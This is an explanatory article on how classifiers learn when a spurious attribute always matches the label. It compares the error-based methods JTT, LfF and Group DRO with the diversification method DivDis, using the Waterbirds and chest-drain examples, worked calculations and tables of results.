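# Learning when a spurious attribute always matches the label: DivDis, D-BAT and related diversification methods

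## When a spurious attribute always matches the label

An image classifier learns from images that people have labeled, and images with the same label often share something besides the property that the label records. Photographs of waterbirds, for example, tend to show water. A classifier that detects water will do well on such photographs and fail on a duck in a field. Most remedies rely on exceptions in the training data, such as a few waterbirds on land. Diversification methods are designed for training data with no exceptions. They train several classifiers that all fit the training data but predict differently on other, unlabeled examples. The classifier that uses the right property is then chosen by a person or with a small amount of further evidence. DivDis and D-BAT are the best-known diversification methods, and ACE is a later one.

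### A training set without exceptions

Take 1,000 training images, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, in which 5% of the images break the usual pairing of bird and background:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 475 | 25 |
| Landbird | 25 | 475 |

Now replace the 50 exceptions with ordinary images:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 500 | 0 |
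| Landbird | 0 | 500 |

The label is meant to record the type of bird, so bird type is the *intended feature*. The background is a *spurious attribute* because it predicts the label in these images but isn't what the label is meant to record. In the first set, the 25 waterbirds on land and the 25 landbirds on water are the *minority groups*. The second set has no minority groups because the background always matches the label, which is called a *complete correlation*.

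Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the training examples (the *source data*). On the first set, a rule that looks only at the background gets 950 of 1,000 images (95%) right but gets every image in both minority groups wrong. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and attribute the model handles worst, measured on test images that include all four combinations. By this measure, the background rule scores 0% and a perfect bird rule scores 100%.

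Methods such as JTT also need those 50 exceptions, because they look for training images that a first model gets wrong and give those images more weight in a second round. On the second set, the background rule makes no mistakes, so a first model that follows it leaves these methods no images to reweight.

When both rules fit the training data, which one ERM learns depends on the inductive biases of the network and its training procedure, according to earlier work summarized by Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*, and a large patch of blue is often simpler than the shape of a bill. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, which introduced DivDis, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained an ordinary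 classifier on a bird dataset from which they had removed the minority groups. Its worst-group accuracy was 7.0%, while random guessing would give 50%.

### Why the source data cannot settle the question

Simplicity bias explains why models often learn the wrong rule, but a better optimizer would not fix the problem. We can compare two rules on the second set: $f_1$, which classifies by bird type, and $f_2$, which classifies by background.

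1. Both rules give the correct output on every training image. Any loss that compares outputs with labels comes out the same for both.
2. If the two rules are equally confident, they also assign the labels the same likelihood. Bayes' rule then leaves the odds between them where they started. With $D$ for the training data, $P(f_1 \mid D)/P(f_2 \mid D) = P(f_1)/P(f_2)$.
3. Held-out images from the same source have the same pairing of bird and background, so validation accuracy ties as well.
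4. Collecting more images from that source only adds more ties.

A preference that somebody held before seeing the data, or that is already built into the training procedure, can break the tie. Early stopping and penalties on large weights are built-in preferences, and they can favor a classifier that relies on the water as easily as one that relies on the bird.

Steps 3 and 4 assume that the correlation is complete in the source, not just in the sample, so collecting more data would never produce an exception. If one image in a thousand were an exception, a sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 37% of the time ($0.999^{1000}$), but a larger sample would eventually include one.

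Even if a rule can use only bird type and background, four different rules fit the training data. The data determine the output for waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, but not for the other two combinations. A rule can therefore answer "waterbird" when the bird is a waterbird, when the background is water, when either is true, or only when both are true. A real network can represent far more rules that fit.

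Lee and colleagues give the set of surviving candidates a definition. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the functions that the network can represent and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the expected loss of $f$ on data from a distribution $p$. The *ε-optimal set* is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}.$$

Suppose the loss is the error rate. If the source follows the first table, the background rule has a loss of 0.05, so any $\varepsilon$ below 0.05 excludes it from the set. Under the second table its loss is zero, so it stays in the set even at $\varepsilon = 0$. Lee and colleagues conclude that source data alone give insufficient reason to prefer any member of the set, and that a learner should keep as many different members as it can.

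All machine learning relies on inductive biases, and a network whose biases happen to favor features of the bird would do fine here. But the source data can't show whether a given network has those biases.

### What a 2026 theorem adds

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a result related to the argument above in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* Their setting has several *environments*, which are labeled datasets collected under different conditions, such as at different hospitals. In their model, the label $Y$ depends on some invariant features in the same way in every environment. The spurious features in environment $e$ equal $\mu^{(e)} Y$ plus Gaussian noise, so $\mu^{(e)}$ sets how strongly they follow the label there. The task is to recover the subspace that contains the invariant features. A candidate subspace passes the test if the relation between its features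 and the label is the same across environments.

If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every environment, this test cannot identify the invariant subspace at any sample size, because the joint distribution of features and labels is also the same in every environment and every subspace passes. When the environments differ in enough directions to expose every spurious feature, the invariant subspace is generically the only one that passes.

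The result is narrower than the paper's title may suggest, because it concerns one criterion in a linear-Gaussian model. The spurious features in that model are noisy, so their correlation with the label need not be perfect. The criterion fails because the correlation is equally strong in every environment. Other information, such as group labels, can still help in that situation. In an experiment on bird images where all environments shared a spurious bias of 0.9, the same authors measured a worst-group accuracy of 0.68 for ERM and 0.79 for Group DRO, which uses group labels to concentrate training on the worst group (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*). With a bias of 0.9, the training data still includes some examples that break the correlation.

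The theorems also don't cover diversification. An unlabeled collection with new combinations of bird and background is something like a second environment, but the criterion compares how labels depend on features across environments, which requires labels in each one.

Zhou and colleagues also prove a conditional, worst-case hardness theorem. They construct cases in which exhaustive search finds the invariant direction from a moderate number of samples, but no efficient algorithm can find it if a certain sparse-recovery problem is as hard as they assume. They do not derive this assumption from the better-known conjectures that motivate it.

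### What has to come from outside

DivDis and D-BAT depend on additional unlabeled data. The important property of these data is the *mix rate*, the share of unlabeled examples on which the intended feature and the spurious attribute indicate different labels. If 300 of 1,000 unlabeled bird images show waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, the mix rate is 0.3. Benoit and colleagues use the "spurious ratio", which is 1 minus the mix rate. The "mix ratio" in the DivDis paper describes the source data instead. At a mix rate of zero, bird type always matches background in the unlabeled images, as it does in the training set, so requiring disagreement on them cannot separate the bird rule from the background rule.

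Unlabeled images can show where candidate rules disagree. Lee and colleagues formalize this by treating two functions as the same if they give the same predictions on the whole unlabeled set. An unlabeled set with all four combinations of bird and background distinguishes all four rules. If the only images where bird and background don't match are waterbirds on land, the bird rule is equivalent to the "either" rule, because each predicts "waterbird" for those images, and the background rule is equivalent to the "both" rule.

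Separating the candidates leaves open which one is right. A few labels from the target data, the data on which the classifier will have to work, can settle that. One labeled waterbird on land eliminates the background rule and the "both" rule, and one labeled landbird on water then decides between the remaining two. The labels help only if they fall on such exceptions, and an image drawn at random from the unlabeled set is an exception with probability equal to the mix rate. At a mix rate of 0.05, it therefore takes 20 labels on average to reach the first useful one.

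Changing the network or its pretraining is another, less visible way to bring in outside information. Pretraining on pictures of birds in many settings could make bird type as easy to use as background, and the network might then learn bird type instead of background. This changes the network's prior preference but adds no evidence about the label.

Finally, a person may know which feature the label should record. Lee and colleagues tried using such knowledge with Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influenced a prediction. Two of their classifiers gave the same answer on a training image while relying on different parts of it, and someone who knew which part mattered could choose between them without any new data. This works best when the two features occupy separate regions. It would be much harder if the spurious attribute were, say, the overall noise level of the image.

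### Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs

Lee and colleagues motivate their method with the diagnosis of pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. The common treatment is a chest drain, a thin tube that shows up on X-rays, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that a radiologist discovered this problem while reviewing the errors of a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Many of the pneumothorax cases the network missed had no drain.

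The classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Guessing would give 0.5. Detection matters most for patients without a drain, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually benign. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in networks trained on CheXpert, another public collection, with an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without.

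The correlation between pneumothorax and chest drains is incomplete, and estimates of it disagree. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues counted drains in 80% of the pneumothorax images in their test set. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used non-expert labels for other images in the same NIH collection and found drains in 49.5% of male and 42.8% of female cases. They note the conflict themselves. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report a test set with drains in 1,692 of 2,665 cases, or 63%.

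In CheXpert, Olesen and colleagues found drains in 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women without a pneumothorax. The corresponding labels for the NIH images come from an automatic classifier, and Pedersen and colleagues don't fully trust them because they found unlabelled drains in three of the five images they inspected. By any of these counts, the data contain many minority examples. The X-rays show that spurious attributes do real harm, but drains and pneumothorax are not completely correlated in these data.

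A spurious attribute can dominate training even when it doesn't always match the label. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases had a drain and 75% of the other images had none. An ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern and 0.23 on images that broke it. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the network usually ranked images with a drain but no pneumothorax above images with a pneumothorax but no drain.

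Kina and Petersen then adjusted the network's scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. The AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on images that broke the pattern and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on images that followed it. The network had evidently kept some information about the lungs. But the correction would be useless under complete correlation, because it divides by the share of healthy patients among those with a drain, which would be zero.

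### The test sets

Natural data seldom have a complete correlation between the spurious attribute and the label, so researchers mostly create one, either by deleting the minority groups from an existing dataset or by joining two images into one. Lee and colleagues deleted the minority groups from three standard datasets and added "-CC" to the dataset names.

- Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Of its 4,795 training images 240 are minority examples, almost exactly the 5% of the first table, and Waterbirds-CC drops them. The unlabeled data are the original validation images, 1,199 of them by the count in *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023).
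- CelebA has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 annotated attributes, and CelebA-CC pairs two attributes so that one always matches the other, for example a slightly open mouth (the label) and lipstick (the spurious attribute).
- MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which the classifier has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither; the spurious attribute is a negation word such as "never" or "nobody", which tends to accompany contradictions.

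The joined pictures give the experimenter more control. In MNIST-CIFAR, each example combines a handwritten digit from MNIST with a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In training, every 0 comes with a car and every 1 with a truck. A companion set replaces the photographs with coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST. The digit is easier to learn, so experimenters make the other picture the intended feature. They can set the mix rate of the unlabeled data to any value by choosing how often the training pairs occur in it.

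## What error-based methods do without minority examples

Giving minority examples more weight is easy when they are labeled, but they usually aren't. Just Train Twice (JTT) and Learning from Failure (LfF) look for them among the training examples that a first model gets wrong or is slow to fit, an approach called *error-based inference*. It relies on the *learning-order assumption* that a network learns the spurious attribute before the intended feature, so that its early errors mark minority examples. A half-trained bird classifier would then rely mostly on the background, and its errors would be waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

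### Why early errors can mark minority examples

Experiments on standard datasets give decent evidence for the assumption. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), they measured its output for the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. For landbirds pictured on land, the output for the background settled much faster than the output for the bird.

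They also prove a version of the assumption for a simplified model of training. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training examples in the majority groups, and let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious attribute and the intended feature. The theorem requires

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

The factor $2\alpha - 1$ is the correlation between attribute and label, which is 0.9 when 95% of the examples follow the usual pairing. Roughly, the intended feature pushes every example toward its correct label at a rate $\beta^c$. The spurious attribute pushes majority examples toward the correct label and minority examples toward the wrong one, both at a rate $\beta^s(2\alpha - 1)$. If the condition holds, there is an early period in which the loss is below $\log 2$, the loss from assigning each label probability 1/2, on every majority example and above it on every minority example.

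With 5% minority examples, the learning-order assumption requires the spurious attribute to be about 1.1 times as strong as the intended feature. With no minority examples, $\alpha = 1$ and the attribute only has to be stronger than the intended feature. Complete correlation therefore makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but it leaves no examples for the part of the theorem about minority examples to apply to. The network still learns the background first, but no training image has a background that conflicts with its label and would reveal this.

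The assumption can also be false when minority examples are present. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of colored digits, where treating the simpler feature as spurious works if the label records the digit but fails if it records the color. When color is the intended feature, a first model would learn it early and classify the minority examples correctly.

### JTT and LfF step by step

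Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues introduced JTT in 2021. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier with ERM and stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the *error set*.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch, counting each example in the error set $\lambda$ times in the loss.

Stopping early matters because a large network eventually memorizes the exceptions as well, which would leave the error set empty.

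LfF, which Nam, Cha and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains two networks together. The first puts extra weight on examples where its loss is already low, which strengthens any bias it has learned. The second puts extra weight on examples where the first has high loss. If an example has loss $\ell_B$ under the first network and $\ell_D$ under the second, its weight for the second network is $\ell_B / (\ell_B + \ell_D)$. A waterbird on land with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75, while a waterbird on water with losses of 0.1 and 0.9 gets 0.1. LfF has no separate error set, and the weights change throughout training.

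Suppose JTT's first classifier goes by background on the 1,000 bird images with 50 exceptions. It misclassifies exactly those 50 images. With $\lambda = 19$, they count as much as the other 950 together ($50 \times 19 = 950$). The weighted error of the background rule rises from 5% to 50%, while the bird rule still makes no errors, so training the second classifier strongly favors the bird rule.

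On the 1,000 images without exceptions, the error set is empty, so $\lambda$ has no effect and the second run minimizes the same loss as the first. The runs can differ in random seed and number of epochs, but JTT has become ordinary ERM. LfF has the same problem, since the first network's loss falls toward zero on every image and there are no minority images to receive the high weights. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) make this argument against both methods in *Agree to Disagree*, the paper that introduced D-BAT.

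### Errors that aren't minority examples

In practice, a first model rarely classifies every training image correctly, especially with early stopping. Its error set will then contain mislabeled images and majority images that are hard to classify, so upweighting that set is different from upweighting minority examples.

Suppose annotators mislabeled 10 of the 1,000 images in the set with no minority examples. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" contradicts the bird rule and the background rule equally. JTT would put such images in the error set and give their wrong labels more weight when training the second classifier. The two rules still tie on every image, so no choice of weights can make the bird rule fit the training data better than the background rule.

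Some majority images are hard to classify, such as a waterbird on a gray beach where little water is visible. The bird and the background still indicate the same label, so the image provides no evidence about which of them defines it. But if a network has trouble recognizing the beach, the bird might be easier for it to use, and extra weight on such images could push it in that direction. The extra weight could equally push the network to get better at recognizing beaches. Reweighting can therefore change which rule the network learns, but only through the network's inductive biases.

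Majority-group images can make up most of what a method flags. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) tested a newer detection method on the standard Waterbirds training set. The method flagged 462 images, 293 of which belonged to the majority groups.

### Group DRO with perfect group labels

Group DRO avoids the detection problem because it uses group labels. It minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently does worst:

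$$\min_f \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. On the set with exceptions, the background rule gets every image in two of the four groups wrong, so its worst-group loss is large and training moves away from it.

Without exceptions, $n_g = 0$ for those two groups and they have no average loss. The maximum is taken over the two remaining groups, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and the background rule fits both perfectly. All waterbirds are now in one group and all landbirds in the other, so the group labels repeat the class labels. Group DRO then balances the loss between the two classes, and its objective favors using the bird over the background no more than ERM's does.

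### Tests from 2022

Lee and colleagues trained ERM, JTT and group DRO on their -CC datasets, whose training sets contain no minority examples. CelebA-CC-1 pairs open mouths with lipstick. In CelebA-CC-2, the label is "attractive" and the spurious attribute is smiling.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds-CC | CelebA-CC-1 | CelebA-CC-2 | MultiNLI-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
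| ERM | 7.0 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 22.8 |
| JTT | 26.5 | 51.2 | 59.8 | 40.5 |
| Group DRO | 47.1 | 59.3 | 61.3 | 39.8 |

JTT and group DRO did worse than random guessing on Waterbirds-CC and beat it by 1 to 11 percentage points on the other tasks. DivDis scored between 68.5% and 85.6% on the four tasks, but it also had unlabeled target data and a few target labels, which the other methods weren't designed to use. Lee and colleagues themselves call the comparison naive.

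JTT did better than ERM on three of the four tasks, which is odd because it had no minority examples to upweight. It doesn't seem to have learned to recognize birds on Waterbirds-CC, where its average accuracy was 44.6%, against 60.5% for ERM. A classifier that had switched to using the bird should have improved average accuracy as well as worst-group accuracy. Group DRO averaged 55.6%, which is close to guessing. Some of its worst-group gain may come from balancing the classes, since Waterbirds-CC has 3,498 landbirds and only 1,057 waterbirds. On MultiNLI-CC, both methods raised average accuracy from 53.2% to about 80%, but the ERM baseline may have been weak. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

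In two further CelebA tasks, accuracy varied widely with the pair of features. With wavy hair as the label and high cheekbones as the spurious attribute, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.9% and group DRO 83.7%, better than DivDis. Presumably hair was easier for the networks to learn than cheekbones, so their biases happened to favor the intended feature. With heavy makeup as the label and big lips as the spurious attribute, ERM scored 23.0% and group DRO 21.7%. Lee and colleagues also list JTT results for these tasks, but part of that row repeats figures they report for other datasets, so it is probably misaligned.

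"Diversify and Disambiguate" also varied the strength of the correlation on MNIST-CIFAR, where each image joins a picture of a digit to one of a vehicle. The "mix ratio" is the share of the training data that comes from a balanced distribution, in which digit and vehicle are unrelated. At a ratio of zero, ERM, JTT and group DRO scored no better than 50% on balanced test data, the score of a classifier that uses only the digit. DivDis exceeded 75%. As the ratio rose, the training data became more like the test data and the gap between DivDis and the other methods closed. Even at a ratio of 0.1, about 5% of the training examples would break the pairing, the same share as in ordinary Waterbirds.

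Pagliardini and colleagues claim that earlier methods cannot improve on ERM at all under complete correlation. For JTT and LfF, they argue this without running either method. They assume that the first model classifies every training example correctly. This assumption is reasonable for their datasets of simple digits, but JTT's gains over ERM in the table above show that the claim is too strong for photographs and text.

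Pagliardini and colleagues ran two other methods on images that stack a 0 or 1 on top of a 7 or 9. The first searches a biased network for an unbiased subnetwork. The subnetworks it found did no better than chance once the top digit was random, and they conclude that the network had already learned to ignore the bottom digit. The second, asymmetric tri-training, is a *domain adaptation* method, meaning it uses unlabeled target data to adapt a classifier to new conditions. They tried four strengths of its diversity penalty, which compares the weights of two classifiers, and none produced a classifier that worked on the target data. Their explanation is that two networks can have quite different weights and still compute the same function of the top digit. They don't give accuracies for either experiment.

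A second domain adaptation method, maximum classifier discrepancy, is similar to diversification in that it trains two classifiers to disagree on target data. Pagliardini and colleagues argue, again without testing it, that it would fail because both classifiers use features from a shared network first trained on the source data alone. If that network has dropped the harder feature, the classifiers can't recover it.

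### Minority examples in the validation data

Error-based methods also need minority examples when somebody chooses their settings, such as JTT's stopping point and $\lambda$. Lee and colleagues reproduce earlier results on the ordinary versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, whose training sets do contain minority examples:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
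|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |
| LfF | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |

Tuning on worst-group accuracy requires validation examples from every group, with group labels. Without them, JTT lost 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods, including group DRO, on small datasets where the strong correlation also held in the validation data. They conclude that having so few minority examples makes tuning and model selection unreliable.

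### Detection methods from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods use signals other than early errors. The three considered here still need examples that break the correlation, and their main experiments use datasets that contain some.

After training has converged, Kumar's method blurs each training image and flags it if the predicted class changes. The reasoning is that the network classifies majority images by a shared rule but has to memorize the exceptions one by one, and memorized predictions change more easily. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Balancing the flagged and unflagged images within each class and retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true group labels instead gave 85.8%. These results come from one dataset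 and one random seed.

This removes the need to choose when to stop, but under complete correlation the network has no exceptions to memorize. If blurring still affected majority images at the same rates, the method would flag about 255 landbirds on land and 37 waterbirds on water. Balancing would then draw a quarter of the training examples from those 37 images, all of which fit the background rule.

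Li and colleagues identify minority examples by their distances in the network's feature space. They compute each class's centroid, the average of its examples' features, and count an example as a minority example if it is closer to another class's centroid than to its own. For instance, a waterbird on land may be closer to the landbird centroid. On Waterbirds, their full method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 91.1%.

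Li and colleagues prove that the distances separate the groups in a simple data model if $(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1$, where $\rho$ is the share of majority examples and $B$ sets the scale of the spurious feature. This condition has the same form as Fazla and Hashemi's, with $B^2$ as the strength of the spurious attribute and 1 as the strength of the intended feature. So although Li and colleagues object to assuming that simple features are spurious, they still need the spurious feature to be stronger than the intended one. Their model also requires $\rho < 1$, which excludes complete correlation. Their procedure leaves out any class in which it finds no deviating examples.

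Li and colleagues, however, fit the correction on validation data in their experiments. In the standard Waterbirds validation set, half the birds of each type appear on the background associated with the other type. The method might therefore help even when background always matches bird type in the training set, but only because the validation set supplies labeled exceptions.

Fazla and Hashemi stay closest to the original idea. They train a deliberately biased network by upweighting the examples with the lowest loss after each epoch. They then average each example's loss over training and cluster the examples into high-loss and low-loss groups. A second network trains with the first network's log-probabilities added to its own outputs, which encourages it to learn what the first one missed. Its losses measure how hard the intended feature is in each image. They use both scores to select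 a tenth of the training data and train an ordinary classifier on it. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced ERM on all the data.

Their hardest test was a colored-digit dataset in which 0.5% of the images were exceptions to the spurious pairing. Their method reached 83.4%, compared with 56.6% for class-balanced ERM, so very few exceptions can be enough. With no exceptions, the clustering step would still return a high-loss group, but it would consist of majority images with unusual backgrounds or wrong labels. The second network would have little to learn, because the first network's outputs would already predict almost every label correctly.

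## DivDis: training classifiers whose predictions are independent

DivDis gets its exceptions from unlabeled data. It trains two or more classifiers together, requires each to fit the source labels, and penalizes them when one classifier's prediction for an unlabeled image gives information about another's. The bird rule and the background rule avoid this penalty on a set of unlabeled images where neither rule's predictions give any information about the other's. Lee and colleagues posted the method in February 2022, and their revised paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2023.

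### The objective

The classifiers share one network, which turns an image into a list of features. Each classifier is a separate output layer, or *head*, on top of that network, and DivDis normally has two. A training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labeled source images and a batch of unlabeled images, and compute every head's predicted probabilities for both.
2. On the source batch, compute each head's cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.
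3. On the unlabeled batch, compute how strongly the heads' predictions depend on each other, and how far each head's label frequencies are from an expected distribution.
4. Adjust the weights of the heads and the shared network to reduce the weighted sum of these losses.

Write $C_i$ for the cross-entropy of head $i$, $I_{ij}$ for the dependence between heads $i$ and $j$, and $R_i$ for the distance of head $i$'s label frequencies from the expected ones. With $N$ heads, the full objective is

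$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i,$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the second and third terms. A step takes about twice as long as a step of ERM, because the network processes two batches. Extra heads add little, since each is only one more output layer.

The cross-entropy term keeps every head accurate on the source data. Without it, a head could become independent of the others by predicting at random.

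The second term is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled data. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of unlabeled images for which head $i$ predicts label $a$ and head $j$ predicts label $b$, and let $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ be the shares for each head separately. Then

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \ln \frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

The mutual information between the two heads' predictions is zero when the predictions are statistically independent and positive otherwise. Without this term, both heads could learn the rule that ERM learns.

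A head can also make its mutual information zero by predicting "waterbird" for every unlabeled image, because a prediction that never varies gives no information about anything. Such a head could still fit the source labels if the network can tell the two collections apart, say because they come from different cameras. The third term prevents this. It measures the divergence of a head's label frequencies on the unlabeled data from a prior $p(y)$ that the user chooses:

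$$R_i = \sum_a p_i(a) \ln \frac{p_i(a)}{p(y=a)}.$$

With a prior of one half for each label, the constant head has a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, and a head that predicts each label half the time has a loss of zero. Lee and colleagues suggest using the source data's label frequencies as the prior if the unlabeled data probably have similar frequencies.

### The penalty on four equal groups

Suppose the unlabeled data contain waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land in equal numbers, which is a mix rate of 0.5. If head 1 classifies by bird type and head 2 by background, each of the four possible pairs of predictions occurs on a quarter of the images. Each head predicts "waterbird" half the time, so $p_i(a)\,p_j(b)$ is also $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$ for every pair. Every logarithm in the sum is therefore $\ln 1 = 0$, so the mutual information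 is 0.

If both heads follow the background, they agree on every image. Two pairs of predictions then occur half the time each and the other two never occur, so

$$I_{12} = \tfrac12 \ln \frac{1/2}{1/4} + \tfrac12 \ln \frac{1/2}{1/4} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

A background head and its exact opposite, which predicts "landbird" whenever there is water, disagree on every image. The other two pairs of predictions now occur half the time each, so the sum is again 0.69.

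| Head 1 | Head 2 | Both predict "waterbird" | Only head 1 does | Only head 2 does | Neither does | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Background | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Background | Background | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Background | Opposite of background | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Bird or background | Bird and background | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.08 |

Lee and colleagues chose independence over plain disagreement because a penalty that counted agreements would be lower for the background head and its opposite, which disagree on every image, than for the bird and background heads, which disagree on half. The opposite head still uses only the background, so it adds no new feature. Mutual information is as high for two opposite heads as for two identical ones, because in both cases one head's prediction determines the other's.

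On these data, the source labels also rule out the opposite head, because it gets every familiar combination wrong. The danger is greater when the network can distinguish source images from unlabeled ones, because a head could then use the background to classify the source images and reverse that rule on the unlabeled ones.

The last row of the table pairs the "either" rule with the "both" rule. Their mutual information is small but not zero, and with an even prior each rule also has a loss of 0.13 under the third term, because it predicts one label for three quarters of the images. Among the four rules that use only bird type and background, the bird rule and the background rule form the only pair with no penalty.

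The argument extends to rules that use anything else in the image. Suppose head 1 follows the background and head 2 is correct on the familiar combinations. Half of the images with water show waterbirds, so head 2 predicts "waterbird" on at least half of them. Half of the images with land show landbirds, so it predicts "waterbird" on at most half of those. Independence requires the two rates to be equal, so both must be one half. Head 2 must therefore also classify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land correctly, so it follows the bird rule.

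But DivDis trains both heads at once, and nothing forces head 1 to use the background. The penalty is also zero if the heads split the exceptions arbitrarily. For example, head 1 could predict "waterbird" for the brighter half of them and "landbird" for the darker half, while head 2 does the reverse. Neither head would then recognize birds. Presumably networks seldom learn such rules because a single feature like bird type is simpler, so DivDis still relies on the network's inductive biases to find meaningful features.

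The calculation also depends on the mix rate. If every unlabeled image were an exception, the bird and background rules would be exact opposites, and DivDis would give a penalty of 0.69 to the pair it is supposed to find.

In practice the heads output probabilities, and the code from Lee and colleagues uses these directly so that the penalty has a gradient. For each unlabeled image, it multiplies the two heads' probabilities, then averages the products over the batch to estimate $p(a,b)$. Less certain predictions can therefore also lower the penalty. If both heads give the correct label a probability of 100% on the familiar combinations but assign 50% to each label on the exceptions, their mutual information is 0.13. That is much lower than 0.69, but still higher than the zero reached when one head confidently predicts the bird and the other confidently predicts the background.

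### Points on a plane

The first experiment uses points in a square. In the source data, one class is in the upper left quadrant and the other is in the lower right. The unlabeled points cover all four quadrants. A vertical boundary and a horizontal boundary both separate the source classes perfectly, and the experimenters chose the vertical one to define the true labels. ERM tends to learn the diagonal between them, which classifies three quarters of the square correctly.

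Lee and colleagues trained a network with two heads on this task. For about the first 100 steps, the cross-entropy fell while the mutual information rose, and both heads learned roughly the same boundary as ERM. Then the mutual information penalty pushed the heads apart, one toward the vertical boundary and the other toward the horizontal one. On their project page, Lee and colleagues compare the penalty to a repulsive force between functions.

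They also trained 20 heads restricted to straight boundaries, which together covered the whole range of such boundaries that fit the source data, including the diagonal. In another version, they added noise to the horizontal coordinate, so that the correct boundary no longer fit the source data perfectly and was harder to learn. One of two heads still found it.

A version with three input dimensions compared DivDis with an ordinary *ensemble*, a set of models trained separately from different random starting points. Despite their different starting points, the ensemble's models all used a roughly equal mix of the three dimensions, while the DivDis heads each relied more on particular ones. These tasks have only two or three features, all easy to use, so they show that the objective works as intended but not that it can overcome a model's strong preference for water over birds.

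### Results under complete correlation

The image and text experiments date from 2022 and 2023. Benoit and colleagues later found that such results depend heavily on the unlabeled data and the choice of network. On Waterbirds-CC, Lee and colleagues trained two heads and chose between them using 16 labeled target images. The ensembles in the comparison also had two members.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC (%) |
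|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8 |
| Ensemble trained for different input gradients | 33.4 |
| Ordinary ensemble, best member selected | 36.0 |
| DivDis | 82.4 |

The ensemble that scored 36.0% is the most informative comparison because it had the same selection step. Labels help only if one of the candidates is good, and separate training evidently produced two poor ones. The method in the second row, from Teney and colleagues (2021), trains models to respond to different parts of the input, without using their predictions on unlabeled data. A single ERM classifier scored only 7.0% on the same task, and it isn't clear why two of them together should do so much better.

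Waterbirds-CC suits the method well, because bird type and background are independent in its unlabeled images, just as in the hand calculation.

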